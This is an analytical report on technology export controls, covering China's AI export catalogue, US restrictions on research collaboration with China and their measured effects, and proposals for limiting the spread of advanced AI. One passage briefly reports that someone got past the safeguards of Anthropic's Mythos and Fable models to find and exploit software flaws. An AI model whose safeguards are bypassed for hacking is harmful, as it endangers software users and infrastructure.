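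The government seems to have wanted to prevent cases like that of Manus, a Chinese start-up that made a popular AI agent. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and that December the American company Meta agreed to buy it for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks and ordered the parties to undo the deal in April 2026. Manus became independent again in August. The ministries used investment law and had to act after the staff had moved. The October announcement requires a change to foreign control of a listed technology's owner to be registered beforehand.

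### Bargaining with Washington

The evidence that China used its restrictions for bargaining is strong for the dual-use controls and weaker for the catalogue. China imposed the October 2025 rules days after an American move, cited that move as a reason, and suspended the rules when the United States made concessions. The rules gave China power through dependence, because foreign manufacturers could not quickly replace Chinese rare earths. The restrictions in the catalogue were not part of that exchange. A ban on magnet-making technology is also of little use in short-term bargaining, because lifting it would not help a car factory that needs magnets next week.

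The October 2026 proposal still had some diplomatic value. Rong calls a legal control list a bargaining chip for China in negotiations over AI governance. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) reports that Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, warned that the move showed how fragile the truce was and that Washington might soon retaliate.

But the draft's timing does not fit simple retaliation. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that the two governments were making progress on AI safety talks and a system for notifying each other of dangerous incidents. They had also recently agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion worth of goods. According to Yuyuan Tantian, officials began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026 and revised its technical thresholds after consulting companies. The ministry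 says the draft isn't aimed at any country. It would say this either way, but the draft does apply to all destinations, whereas the December 2024 order named the United States.

### Preventing misuse

The ministry gives misuse as its main reason for the AI controls, and some entries fit that reason well. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and restrict AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities. The ministry warned that criminals or other non-state groups could use such tools against critical infrastructure. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the hacking abilities of frontier models such as Anthropic's Mythos had worried Beijing. Reuters also reported in July that officials had discussed with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreign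 access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

The rules for general-purpose models fit this motive badly. Open release gets an automatic licence, even though the developer of an open-weight model cannot take it back or watch how people use it. A private transfer to one identified foreign company, which officials could investigate in advance, gets a full review. Yuyuan Tantian defends openness by arguing that many people can test an open model for safety, even if few can afford to train one. That is a serious argument for publishing models, but it does not explain why a private transfer should need closer scrutiny. Protecting Chinese companies' ownership and market position explains it better, since open release wins users around the world while a private transfer may strengthen a single competitor.

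### Foreign factories and research agreements

Controls on goods have disrupted foreign factories much faster than controls on know-how. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them. In May, Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it was short of magnets. A factory that already has its machines and trained staff can keep running without new Chinese know-how, so controls on know-how mainly affect plants not yet built.

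India offers the clearest examples. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that Reliance Industries had paused a plan to make lithium-ion cells after the Chinese company Hithium withdrew from talks on licensing its technology. Reliance said its plans had not changed. In July 2025 Bloomberg had reported that Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, had sent more than 300 Chinese engineers and technicians home from its Indian factories, although no entry in the catalogue covers phone assembly. Chinese officials had reportedly been discouraging transfers of equipment and skills to India by word of mouth. Companies therefore have no written rule to challenge, and it is hard to tell how much of the effect is due to the catalogue.

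Other projects have continued, including Ford's construction of a battery plant in Michigan that uses technology licensed from the Chinese company CATL. The companies made their agreement in 2023, before the battery restrictions, which cover making cathode material rather than assembling cells. The restrictions may be a bigger problem for Chinese cathode makers, some of which want to build plants abroad to avoid tariffs and now need permission to use their best methods there.

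The October 2026 announcement is too recent to have had measurable effects on research agreements, but a Chinese company may already have to register a licensing deal it signed years ago, because the announcement covers unfinished exports. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer quoted by China Money Network, expects the registration requirement to affect investments, intellectual property deals and company sales, especially in biopharmaceuticals. Under the final rules, drug companies could still license many of their discoveries abroad, and joint research using foreign resources could qualify for an automatic licence.

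China's draft exempts only technology that is already public, so it protects scientists less than the American fundamental research exclusion, which usually lets them discuss work with foreign colleagues before they publish it. A Chinese laboratory may therefore have to register an unpublished method for training large models if it licenses the method to a foreign partner, even if both plan to publish it a few months later.

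## Research collaboration between the United States and China since 2018

By the 2010s the United States and China were each other's largest partners in scientific research. Chinese students earned 17% of American doctorates in science and engineering in 2020. From 2018, American agencies investigated scientists who had hidden their links with China, and by 2026 some agencies were moving to forbid even openly declared work with most of China's leading universities. Databases now record who wrote millions of scientific papers and what those papers cite, so economists can estimate how much these restrictions harm science far better than they can estimate the effects of CoCom or Britain's machinery ban.

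### From hidden ties to open collaboration

The Justice Department began its China Initiative in November 2018 to stop economic espionage. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2022) reports that the initiative openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted about two dozen. These academics were usually accused of failing to tell a funding agency about a Chinese post, grant or contract, and most were not accused of stealing anything.

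In August 2018 the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, asked universities to examine undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the agency had investigated at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and 90% of the cases involved China (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024, *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*). Some of the scientists lost their grants or their jobs, but few faced criminal investigation. An undisclosed tie can be a problem even if nobody steals anything, because a scientist with two employers may have promised both the same working hours or the same discovery.

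Visa limits applied even to people who had not concealed anything. In 2018 the State Department shortened visas for Chinese graduate students in sensitive fields, and in May 2020 President Trump barred graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion". The Biden administration kept that ban. The East is Read's *The unbearable weight of 0.1% visa rejections* recounts that in June 2024 Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, said he wanted more Chinese students to come for the humanities and more Indian students for the sciences. He was referring to the sciences in general, including those with no military use.

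In 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF) began requiring the lead scientists on its recent grants to certify every year that they did not belong to a "malign" foreign talent recruitment programme (Marshall University, *NSF Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program (MFTRP) Certification Requirements*). This rule still concerned a scientist's personal obligations to a foreign government, but in 2026 agencies began to address collaboration itself.

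In July 2026 NSF announced that it would stop funding work with institutions on the government's restricted lists, or with their employees. It had previously weighed the risks and benefits of each project (Quaggin 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). The lists name hundreds of leading Chinese universities and national laboratories (SEJ, *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*). UCSF points out to its researchers that government departments drew up the lists under different laws and for different purposes, including export control and financial sanctions. NSF planned to introduce the ban during the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026.

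The Pentagon moved faster. In July it added some of China's most prominent universities to its own list, according to the state newspaper China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026). In August it gave 30 American universities, reportedly including Harvard and MIT, two weeks to review their foreign partnerships and end any problematic ones, or risk losing funding (ABC News, *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions*, 2026). By October all 30 had complied, taking more than 80 steps to end relationships. Some of these steps were precautionary and involved institutions that were not on the list (*Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities*, 2026).

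The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed the widest rule in May 2026. Zhang's *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (2026) reports that it would bar federal grant money from any collaboration with countries that the government considers adversaries or subjects to certain security restrictions. A political appointee could make exceptions. OMB cited the Wolf Amendment, which has stopped NASA from working bilaterally with China since 2011, but its rule would also cover projects with many partners. One Chinese member could force American grant holders out of a physics consortium of a thousand people. In August the Senate passed a spending bill that blocked the rule until 11 December, according to China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026). The *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), introduced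 in the House in May, would apply a ban on working with listed institutions to all federal research funding.

| Measure | Date | What it restricts | Could a scientist comply by disclosing the tie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Initiative | 2018–2022 | Theft and undisclosed ties | Yes, except in cases of theft |
| NIH investigations | From 2018 | Undisclosed foreign money and posts | Usually |
| Visa limits | From 2018 | Entry and length of stay | No |
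| NSF talent programme rule | 2025 | Membership of certain foreign programmes | No |
| Pentagon audits | 2026 | Relationships with listed institutions | No |
| NSF collaboration policy | Announced 2026 | Work with listed institutions and their staff | No |
| OMB rule | Proposed 2026 | Work with entire countries | No, without an official exception |

A ban on working with some foreigners could also subject ordinary laboratories to export controls again. The campaign group Stand Up for Science told OMB that the agency's rule would disqualify federally funded work from the fundamental research exclusion, which exempts open research from those controls. If so, an American professor might need an export licence to discuss unpublished results with a foreign student, even one from a friendly country.

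### Convictions and collapsed prosecutions

The clearest cases of theft targeted companies. In 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of plotting to steal jet engine secrets from GE Aviation. He had lured a GE engineer to China with an invitation to speak at a university, so academic exchange can serve as cover for spying.

Prosecutors had much less success with academics. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of tax offences and of lying about his part in a Chinese talent programme, but nobody accused him of passing on secrets. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee, and the courts eventually threw out every conviction of Feng Tao of the University of Kansas. After Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, was arrested in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. The government dropped all the charges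 against him a year later. Thorp (2022), the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, wrote in the editorial *The China Initiative must end* that there was "very little, if any evidence" that real trade secrets had reached China prematurely.

Criminal cases are a poor measure of leaks, because a prosecutor needs proof about a particular person and may not want to reveal how the government got it. Intelligence agencies could know of losses that were never prosecuted. Investigators also spent much of their effort on disclosure forms, which are weak evidence of whether a scientist gave anything away. Even so, the Justice Department looked for espionage for four years and documented hardly any theft from universities.

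### Papers and citations in the life sciences

Jia and colleagues studied whether the NIH investigations had harmed scientists who were never under investigation. They identified 35,140 senior life scientists in the United States who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014. They compared them with 78,086 who had published with other foreigners during those years but had no Chinese co-authors up to 2018. They followed both groups from 2015 to 2021, allowing for each scientist's ethnicity and earlier productivity.

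After 2018, the scientists with Chinese links published about 2% fewer biomedical papers than expected from the comparison group, and their biomedical papers received about 10% fewer citations. Before the investigations, the two groups had followed similar trends.

The 2% loss comes to roughly 4,400 papers a year, because the affected scientists were a large and unusually productive group who had each published an average of almost six biomedical papers a year. The total includes some double counting, since a paper can have more than one senior author. The group included more than 160 scientists for every one known to be under investigation. The loss was no worse at universities with publicly reported investigations than elsewhere, which suggests that scientists were reacting to news about other people's cases. They did not make up for the lost Chinese collaborations by working more with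 other countries.

The fall in citations could mean that the papers became less useful or that other scientists became less willing to cite them. Chinese scientists may account for some of the fall, since they began citing American work less in the same period, and American scientists with Chinese collaborators probably had more readers in China than other American scientists did.

The researchers also interviewed 12 scientists, most of whom said the tensions had damaged their research. NIH had suspended the funding of two of them for several years, and one of the two had almost closed their lab. Others had depended on equipment in China or recruited their best students through Chinese colleagues. Some felt they had to choose between federal grants and their work with China, because any mistake in reporting a collaboration might bring intense scrutiny.

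### Students and researchers of Chinese descent

Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, studied students as well as established scientists. They collected online CVs from 129,223 people who started doctorates in science or engineering between 2008 and 2019, and used names to infer who was ethnically Chinese. From 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an American university, relative to other students, a drop equal to 15% of the average rate. Among those from the best undergraduate universities, the drop was 5.7 points. Students who turned away from the United States mostly went to other English-speaking countries instead of staying in China. By a rough calculation, the United States lost 5,760 Chinese doctoral students in four years.

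Ethnically Chinese graduates of American universities became 4% less likely to take their first job in the United States. The study compared 45,177 ethnically Chinese scientists already working in the country with 228,139 similar colleagues. The ethnically Chinese group's output fell by 8% overall and by 11% in American journals, and they became 10% more likely to stop publishing.

These changes began two years before the China Initiative. They also affected ethnically Chinese researchers who had no Chinese co-authors or grants, and the fall in enrolment was larger in Republican-leaning states. Flynn and colleagues conclude that students and scientists were reacting mainly to perceived hostility and only partly to formal rules. The study's estimates therefore reflect the effects of the whole deterioration in relations since 2016, including Donald Trump's first presidential campaign. Repealing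 all the rules might recover only part of the loss.

Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities about their fears. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more, usually because they feared that a mistake on a form could get them into legal trouble. But 89% of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

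The survey probably exaggerates the problem. The sample was not random, so the most worried scientists may have been the most likely to answer, and some respondents may have given the answers they thought were expected. The researchers warn that both biases would make the China Initiative look more harmful than it was. Respondents who felt unsafe mentioned anti-Asian violence almost as often as government investigations. Scientists who think about leaving also may not go, and Xie and colleagues found that very few had moved back to China compared with the number who had stayed.

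Returns to China were nevertheless rising. The researchers used the addresses on more than 2.3 million papers and found that by 2018 three to five times as many Chinese-origin scientists were going back each year as in 2005–2010. Returns then rose faster in most fields, reaching five to six times the 2005–2010 level by 2021. China was attracting scientists with money and prestige long before the investigations began, so American policy can explain only the acceleration. A few of those who left were important to the technologies the United States most wanted to protect. Song-Chun Zhu, who had directed a computer vision and learning centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, became dean of Peking University's AI institute.

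In 2024 Monica Bertagnolli, then director of the NIH, acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian and Asian American researchers. She called this an unintended consequence.

### The pandemic and China's own restrictions

Covid-19 closed laboratories and borders in 2020, so a fall in joint papers after that year cannot be due entirely to policy. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022), a study of papers from 2016 to 2021, gives several causes for the decline in joint American and Chinese publications. It suggests that most of the drop came from Chinese nationals and Chinese Americans working less with colleagues in China, but says this needs more research.

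Growth in joint AI research slowed too. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2023, the number of AI papers with authors from both countries roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but grew only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021, the slowest rate since 2010. The two countries still published more AI papers together than any other pair. AI researchers need less from each other than biologists do, since they can often share code and data online without visiting a laboratory. The losses measured in medicine may therefore be a poor guide to those in AI.

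The pandemic could not have affected the results of Flynn and colleagues, whose data end in 2019. Jia and colleagues included two pandemic years, but they found that the gap between their two groups opened in 2019 and that leaving out papers about Covid made no difference. Citations also fell further in fields that relied more on NIH money, as one would expect if the investigations were responsible. They fell further still in fields with a lot of collaboration between Americans and Chinese, but this is weaker evidence because China's long border closure would have hurt the same fields most.

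China's government also made collaboration harder. From July 2019 it tightened the rules on sharing human genetic samples and data with foreigners. The change came less than a year after the NIH letter and affected some of the same medical research, so their effects are hard to separate. In March 2020 China stopped encouraging its academics to publish in international journals. It had also run programmes since the 2000s to recruit its scientists back from abroad, although Flynn and colleagues found no increase after 2016 in the share of ethnically Chinese students who enrolled in Chinese universities. The technology catalogue adds another barrier for unpublished work, but the main studies use data from before its recent expansion.

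### Which country lost more

A government concerned with relative gains could accept some damage to its own science if its rival's suffered more. The evidence on which country's science suffered more is contradictory. Flynn and colleagues compared two groups among 11,977 researchers in China, those who had relied heavily on American science and those who had relied on British science. The first group's output fell by about 2% relative to the second, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Meanwhile, ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States were publishing 8% less. On these figures, by 2019 the tensions had weakened American science without measurably weakening China's.

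Jia and colleagues got a different result when they compared whole fields of research in the United States and China with those in 48 other countries. In fields where the affected American scientists' citations had dropped by an extra ten percentage points, total output from 2019 to 2021 was about 3.4% lower in the United States and 5.3% lower in China. This suggests that both countries lost output, China somewhat more, but it is only a correlation between fields, and the period includes the pandemic.

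Neither result is conclusive. The first could miss harm that affected all Chinese researchers equally, including those who relied on British work, and the second cannot show that American investigations caused the Chinese slowdown. Researchers who moved from the United States to Canada or Britain kept working, so science as a whole lost less than American science did. A restriction harms the country that imposes it less if a rival's best students go to an ally instead of returning home, provided the ally shares what they discover.

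### Projects that never began

These figures come only from published papers, and a medical study can take years to reach a journal. Most of the scientists Jia and colleagues interviewed were reluctant to start or continue projects with China. Projects abandoned in 2019 might have produced papers in 2023 or later, after the data end, so Jia and colleagues think they may have underestimated the long-run harm.

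In an experiment, American policymakers and scientists were both less likely to support a research proposal when a key collaborator worked in China rather than Germany (Furnas, Jia and colleagues, 2026, *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*). The proposals were otherwise identical. When participants did support the Chinese version, they attached conditions more often. The penalty was similar across scientific fields, and Asian scientists applied it too. A real reviewer might have good reasons for extra caution about China, so the difference in treatment isn't necessarily a mistake.

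Comparisons between groups of scientists also miss losses that everyone shares. If an American and a Chinese laboratory would together have invented a better microscope, scientists in both groups have to work without it, so the gap between the groups doesn't change. Citation data also leave out the patients who would have benefited from a new drug and the hours researchers spend asking university lawyers whether they may answer a colleague's email. Some of these losses could be large, and nobody has a convincing way to estimate them.

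### Joint work and the case for banning it

Critics of the bans argue that open publication and travel carry far more knowledge than theft does, and the citation data support them. About a fifth of the references in papers by China-based teams were to American work, according to Flynn and colleagues. That share fell by about 6.5% after 2016, compared with citations of British work, and by more for recent papers. Chinese scientists were still learning a great deal from American journals after this decline, and a ban on joint projects leaves those journals open to them. Much of the knowledge people carry has also stayed in the United States, because about 87% of Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering remained there.

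Supporters of a ban can reply that joint work teaches things a paper leaves out. In 1976 the Bucy report ranked active teaching far above written documents as a way to transfer technology. A postdoctoral researcher who spends two years in a laboratory learns which steps fail and how to fix them. Some of this know-how has gone to institutions close to the Chinese army. In 2025 Republicans on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party counted more than 1,400 papers from a two-year period that had both Pentagon funding and Chinese co-authors. Over half involved organisations linked to China's defence research and industry. The Republicans objected that American taxpayers were openly helping a potential enemy, an objection that did not depend on proving theft.

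It might be worth losing a few thousand papers a year, most of them minor, to keep one important weapons technology from the Chinese army for several years. Bans based on published lists also have an advantage over criminal investigations, because scientists can check the rule in advance. The director of the Asian American Scholar Forum, quoted in *Pandora's Box*, said that written and specific policies help to reduce racial bias, though the comment was about NIH's conduct and did not endorse a ban. Fear of a vague rule seems to have caused much of the damage since 2018, so a clear rule might do less damage for each partnership it ends.

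But the military argument doesn't justify bans as broad as those agencies adopted or proposed in 2026. NSF's policy depends on where a colleague works, so it treats research on birdsong and research on radar the same way. The chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP said in *Moolenaar* (2026), a press release about the Pentagon audits, that institutions should "prioritize America's technological dominance". This is an argument about the balance of power, and it would justify ending collaboration in civilian fields too. He also said that taxpayers should never subsidise China's military ambitions, which would justify a much narrower rule.

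A broad ban would also do the United States more harm now that China leads in some fields. Steven Kivelson, a physicist at Stanford, told China Daily that Chinese researchers led the world in many aspects of making and studying bulk quantum materials, and that losing contact with them would harm his work. The Soviet Union had much less to offer American visitors when the Corson panel studied scientific exchange in 1982. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, warned OMB that cutting these ties would also leave the United States knowing less about what China can do. Kivelson accepted that real security risks needed attention, but said that Stanford already forbids classified research and most proprietary research on its campus.

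A CSIS analysis of the NIH study suggests that limiting China's access to American research may be worthwhile for security whatever the wider effects, but that policymakers should know what those effects are. So far they know only the effects of earlier measures, which scared scientists away from some partnerships without banning them. The Pentagon's audits could help economists measure the effects of a ban by comparing laboratories that had to end a Chinese partnership in the autumn of 2026 with similar ones whose partners were not on the list. Partnerships ended as a precaution will make the two groups harder to tell apart.

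## Advanced AI: the economic case for limiting its spread and the regimes proposed

Some writers on AI think it could let one country produce almost everything in the world, which no government in the earlier cases expected of a civilian technology. Most economists expect a much smaller effect. But if those writers are right, the leading country has a stronger reason to withhold AI than Britain had to withhold spinning machines, and every other country has a stronger reason to demand a share.

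Some people fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and have separately proposed treaties to limit its spread or stop its development. These treaties would restrict some of the same chips and research, but for a different purpose.

### Growth that speeds up

Tom Davidson makes the economic argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a post he describes as speculative. He asks whether the leading country could gain a "decisive strategic advantage" through growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. The term is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, and it means enough superiority to dominate the world completely. Davidson leaves aside whether others would use force to stop the leading country.

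In recent history, countries have doubled their output about every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their outputs stays the same. Davidson thinks this would change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can automate both mental and physical work. A country can already use its output to build more machines, but it cannot quickly produce more workers. With AGI, it could spend its output on AI systems and robots that do people's work, then spend what they produce on more of them, so its growth rate would rise as its economy grew.

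Davidson illustrates this with a simple equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is a country's starting output, Y(t) is its output after t years, and k sets the strength of the feedback. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Suppose two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, and k is 0.02 a year.

| Years | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate |
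|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4% | 2% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 | 7% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 20% | 3.3% |
| 24 | 50.0 | 1.9 | 26.0 | 100% | 3.8% |

After 24 years, the leader is 26 times as large as its rival, whereas with ordinary growth it would still be twice as large. In year 25 the equation gives the leader infinite output, so it cannot hold for long, and Davidson accepts that growth would eventually stop at the limits of technology. In this version, the leader wins because it started bigger, and it does not need better AI than its rival.

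### Trade, copying and other objections

The model assumes that the countries do not trade and that technology does not spread between them. Davidson calls these assumptions unrealistic and considers what happens without them.

Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so the largest trading bloc has the advantage. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it refused to trade, the other three-quarters could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country would therefore need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks a lead in AI might be enough to give the United States that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he reckons that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, from a third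 of it to eight-thirds, the American share would be 73%. The share itself cannot rise eightfold from a quarter.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

Refusing to trade would also reduce the leader's own output. Suppose the two countries in the table joined their economies and each kept its share of total output. After ten years the leader would produce 5.0 instead of 3.3, and the follower 2.5 instead of 1.25. A leader that refused would therefore give up a third of its potential output in order to halve the follower's.

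No country makes everything it needs. Without ASML, the United States would have to rediscover how to build the most advanced lithography machines before it could make more chips. Davidson replies that if a break in trade cut every country's output by two-thirds, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. Its threat to stop trading would be credible, so it might get a trade deal that preserved its lead. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, and if its economy was doubling every year, it would soon make up the loss. But a supplier with no competitors, such as ASML, might demand a large share of the gains, because it could wait and sell to the country in second place.

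Davidson takes copying more seriously, because countries behind the frontier can adopt technologies that the leader had to discover. Japan and China both grew faster than the United States by doing this. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying and improving American training methods. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, a single graph of how performance rose with computing power made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Foreign companies can also train their models on an American model's answers, and take apart any robot or chip they can buy.

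The leading country's companies would also spread the technology. They would have plenty of AI to do mental work, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials would be abroad. An American company might therefore sell a German factory an AI system that shows its workers how to build better robots. Competition between American companies could leave much of the profit with the factory, and the robots would be in Germany, where they could build more. A government that wanted its economy to outgrow others would have to ban many of these profitable sales.

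Copying may still be too slow to matter. If AI did a century's research in a year, a new product would be long out of date by the time a foreign company had taken six months to understand it. This applies mainly if the copier has no comparable AI, since a company with AI only slightly behind the frontier could speed up its copying too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises the assumption that a temporary lead in AI becomes a lasting one, partly on the grounds that improvements in computing efficiency speed up everyone's development.

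The last objection Davidson considers is about precedent. If 51 of 100 equal groups formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Groups invited to join the first bloc might foresee this and refuse. He finds the objection unconvincing for a single country, whose government could stop part of the country from breaking away, or for a bloc united by an ideology such as democracy.

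He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to block the spread of its technology. He thinks this would most likely happen through the United States and its allies extending their existing chip controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. The leader could then make its position permanent by claiming the resources of space, which include nearly all of the sun's energy, since less than a billionth of it reaches the Earth.

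### Slower growth

Most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth nearly this much. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected predictions about the American economy from 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies and AI policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public (group sizes are from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study). The median respondent in every group expected growth of about 2.5% a year, somewhat above the usual official forecasts of around 2%.

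The researchers also asked about a scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks and robots could help in any home or factory. Even then, the economists expected growth of only about 3.5%. They explained their general forecasts by citing slow adoption, infrastructure shortages, an unfavourable population trend and the modest effects of earlier general-purpose technologies.

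If a leader grew at 3.5% a year for 20 years and its rival at 2.5%, a twofold lead would become a 2.4-fold lead. That increase of about a fifth would be valuable in a long rivalry, but it is small enough that the cost of a restriction could outweigh it. In Davidson's example, the lead becomes sixfold.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive, so better models alone will not settle the dispute. In theoretical models where AI automates both production and research, growth can accelerate much as Davidson describes. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if developers create AI that can broadly replace human labour. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, but his estimate is for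 near-term adoption and doesn't cover a case where machines could do almost all work.

The most useful evidence would come from industries where AI and robots can already do most of the work. If their output keeps accelerating, Davidson's argument becomes more plausible, but if they run short of land, electricity or permits, the economists' caution seems more justified. The survey closed in February 2026, and some respondents may have changed their minds since.

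### Withholding AI or insisting on access

The leader in AI could treat Davidson's argument as a reason to restrict the technology, although Davidson does not recommend this. He points out that shutting out other democracies to dominate them would make the whole world poorer and offend many Americans. He thinks a small group that had seized power in a coup might be more willing to try it.

The argument gives other countries a reason to insist on access early. In the example, the follower's share of the two countries' combined output falls from a third to less than 4% over 24 years. Countries that control a chokepoint such as lithography can use it to bargain for access now, but may not be able to once the leader's AI can design a replacement.

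In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly it could withdraw access to advanced AI. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), on 12 June the Commerce Department required the American developer Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including those living in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners from the order on Mythos, the more specialised model. Foreign users regained access to Fable on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

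The reported reason was that someone had found a way to bypass the models' safeguards and could use the models to find and exploit software flaws. Although this reason concerned security rather than economics, businesses abroad still lost access to the models. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports attempts in the G7 to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most capable AI.

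Restrictions may also push customers to other suppliers. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries may turn to Chinese AI. The think tank CEPA says they may also turn to open-weight models, which no government can suddenly switch off. Lawfare calls it a fallacy that denying AI to rivals keeps the United States ahead, but accepts that a hostile user could do real harm with a model as good at hacking as Mythos.

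Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Russia, China and even Europe, a US ally, spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Few countries could afford to do the same with frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the rest negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control, keep open-weight models in reserve and pool their resources with neighbours.

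### NPT+ and the price of exclusion

Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, describe a more formal bargain, which they call NPT+ after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would limit advanced AI to a few states, agree on rules or norms for how those states may use it, and compensate the states that go without. The excluded states might use the AI through an API, so that the model stayed on the owner's computers.

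Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager write mainly about military risks, but they also expect states to turn faster economic growth into power. They favour considering NPT+ because it has a strong historical precedent and requires less of the great powers than other treaties. Under it, those powers keep the technology and don't have to let inspectors into their laboratories.

Such a regime faces three obstacles. First, it tends to erode, because excluded states lose economically and companies in the leading states want to sell to them. This pressure grows as the danger seems to recede, which is one explanation for why the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom. Second, the great powers may neglect the regime by letting friendly states break the rules or by failing to keep up the rewards and threats that make others comply. Third, members have to detect violations. They can probably track chips,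 but AI software is harder to monitor than nuclear material.

The bargain also depends on whether other countries can benefit from AI without having the technology or its most dangerous inputs. Emery‑Xu and colleagues leave this open. If advanced AI needed only the chips that ordinary businesses use, countries would lose too much from a ban on those chips to accept one. An API solves part of the problem, since a hospital in Kenya could use a model without anyone in Kenya holding a copy. But the model's owner can cut off access, as happened to foreign customers in June 2026.

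Fully compensating countries for giving up advanced AI would defeat the purpose of a control meant to preserve a balance of power. A country that renounces nuclear weapons can receive a reactor without becoming much of a military threat, but the civilian benefit of AI is higher productivity, which itself shifts power between states. But a leading country worried only about accidents could share all the income from AI and be no less safe.

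Partial compensation could still make the follower's citizens much better off. After 24 years in Davidson's example, the leader could double the follower's income by giving away 4% of its own output. The follower's citizens would be richer than ever, but they would depend on a payment that a foreign government could stop. If they invested the money in their own AI and robots, their economy would start to catch up, so a leader determined to stay ahead would want them to spend it on consumption.

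Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager accept that NPT+ would divide the world into haves and have-nots. As an alternative, they consider an international monopoly, in which a single body would develop the most advanced AI. American officials proposed something similar for nuclear technology in 1946. If members shared control as well as income, the monopoly would address the balance of power more directly, but they would have to give up some sovereignty and trust that no rival could capture the institution.

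### An agreement on chips

Haydn Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, focusing on the advanced chips that developers need to train frontier models. An international agency would set safety and security standards for frontier AI, and members of the agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the best chips to any state that did not meet the standards. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly lets its members export nuclear material only to states that accept safeguards.

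The agreement would need few participants, because many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide. By comparison, each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between six and 59. The agreement would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips, so most businesses would never notice the rules. States would also find it hard to stockpile chips, because each generation is soon out of date.

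Belfield would begin by giving every advanced chip a unique number and recording its owners. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to start the register. Later steps would add random audits and features built into the chip, such as a way to check its location. Members would withhold chips from states outside the agreement only in the final step.

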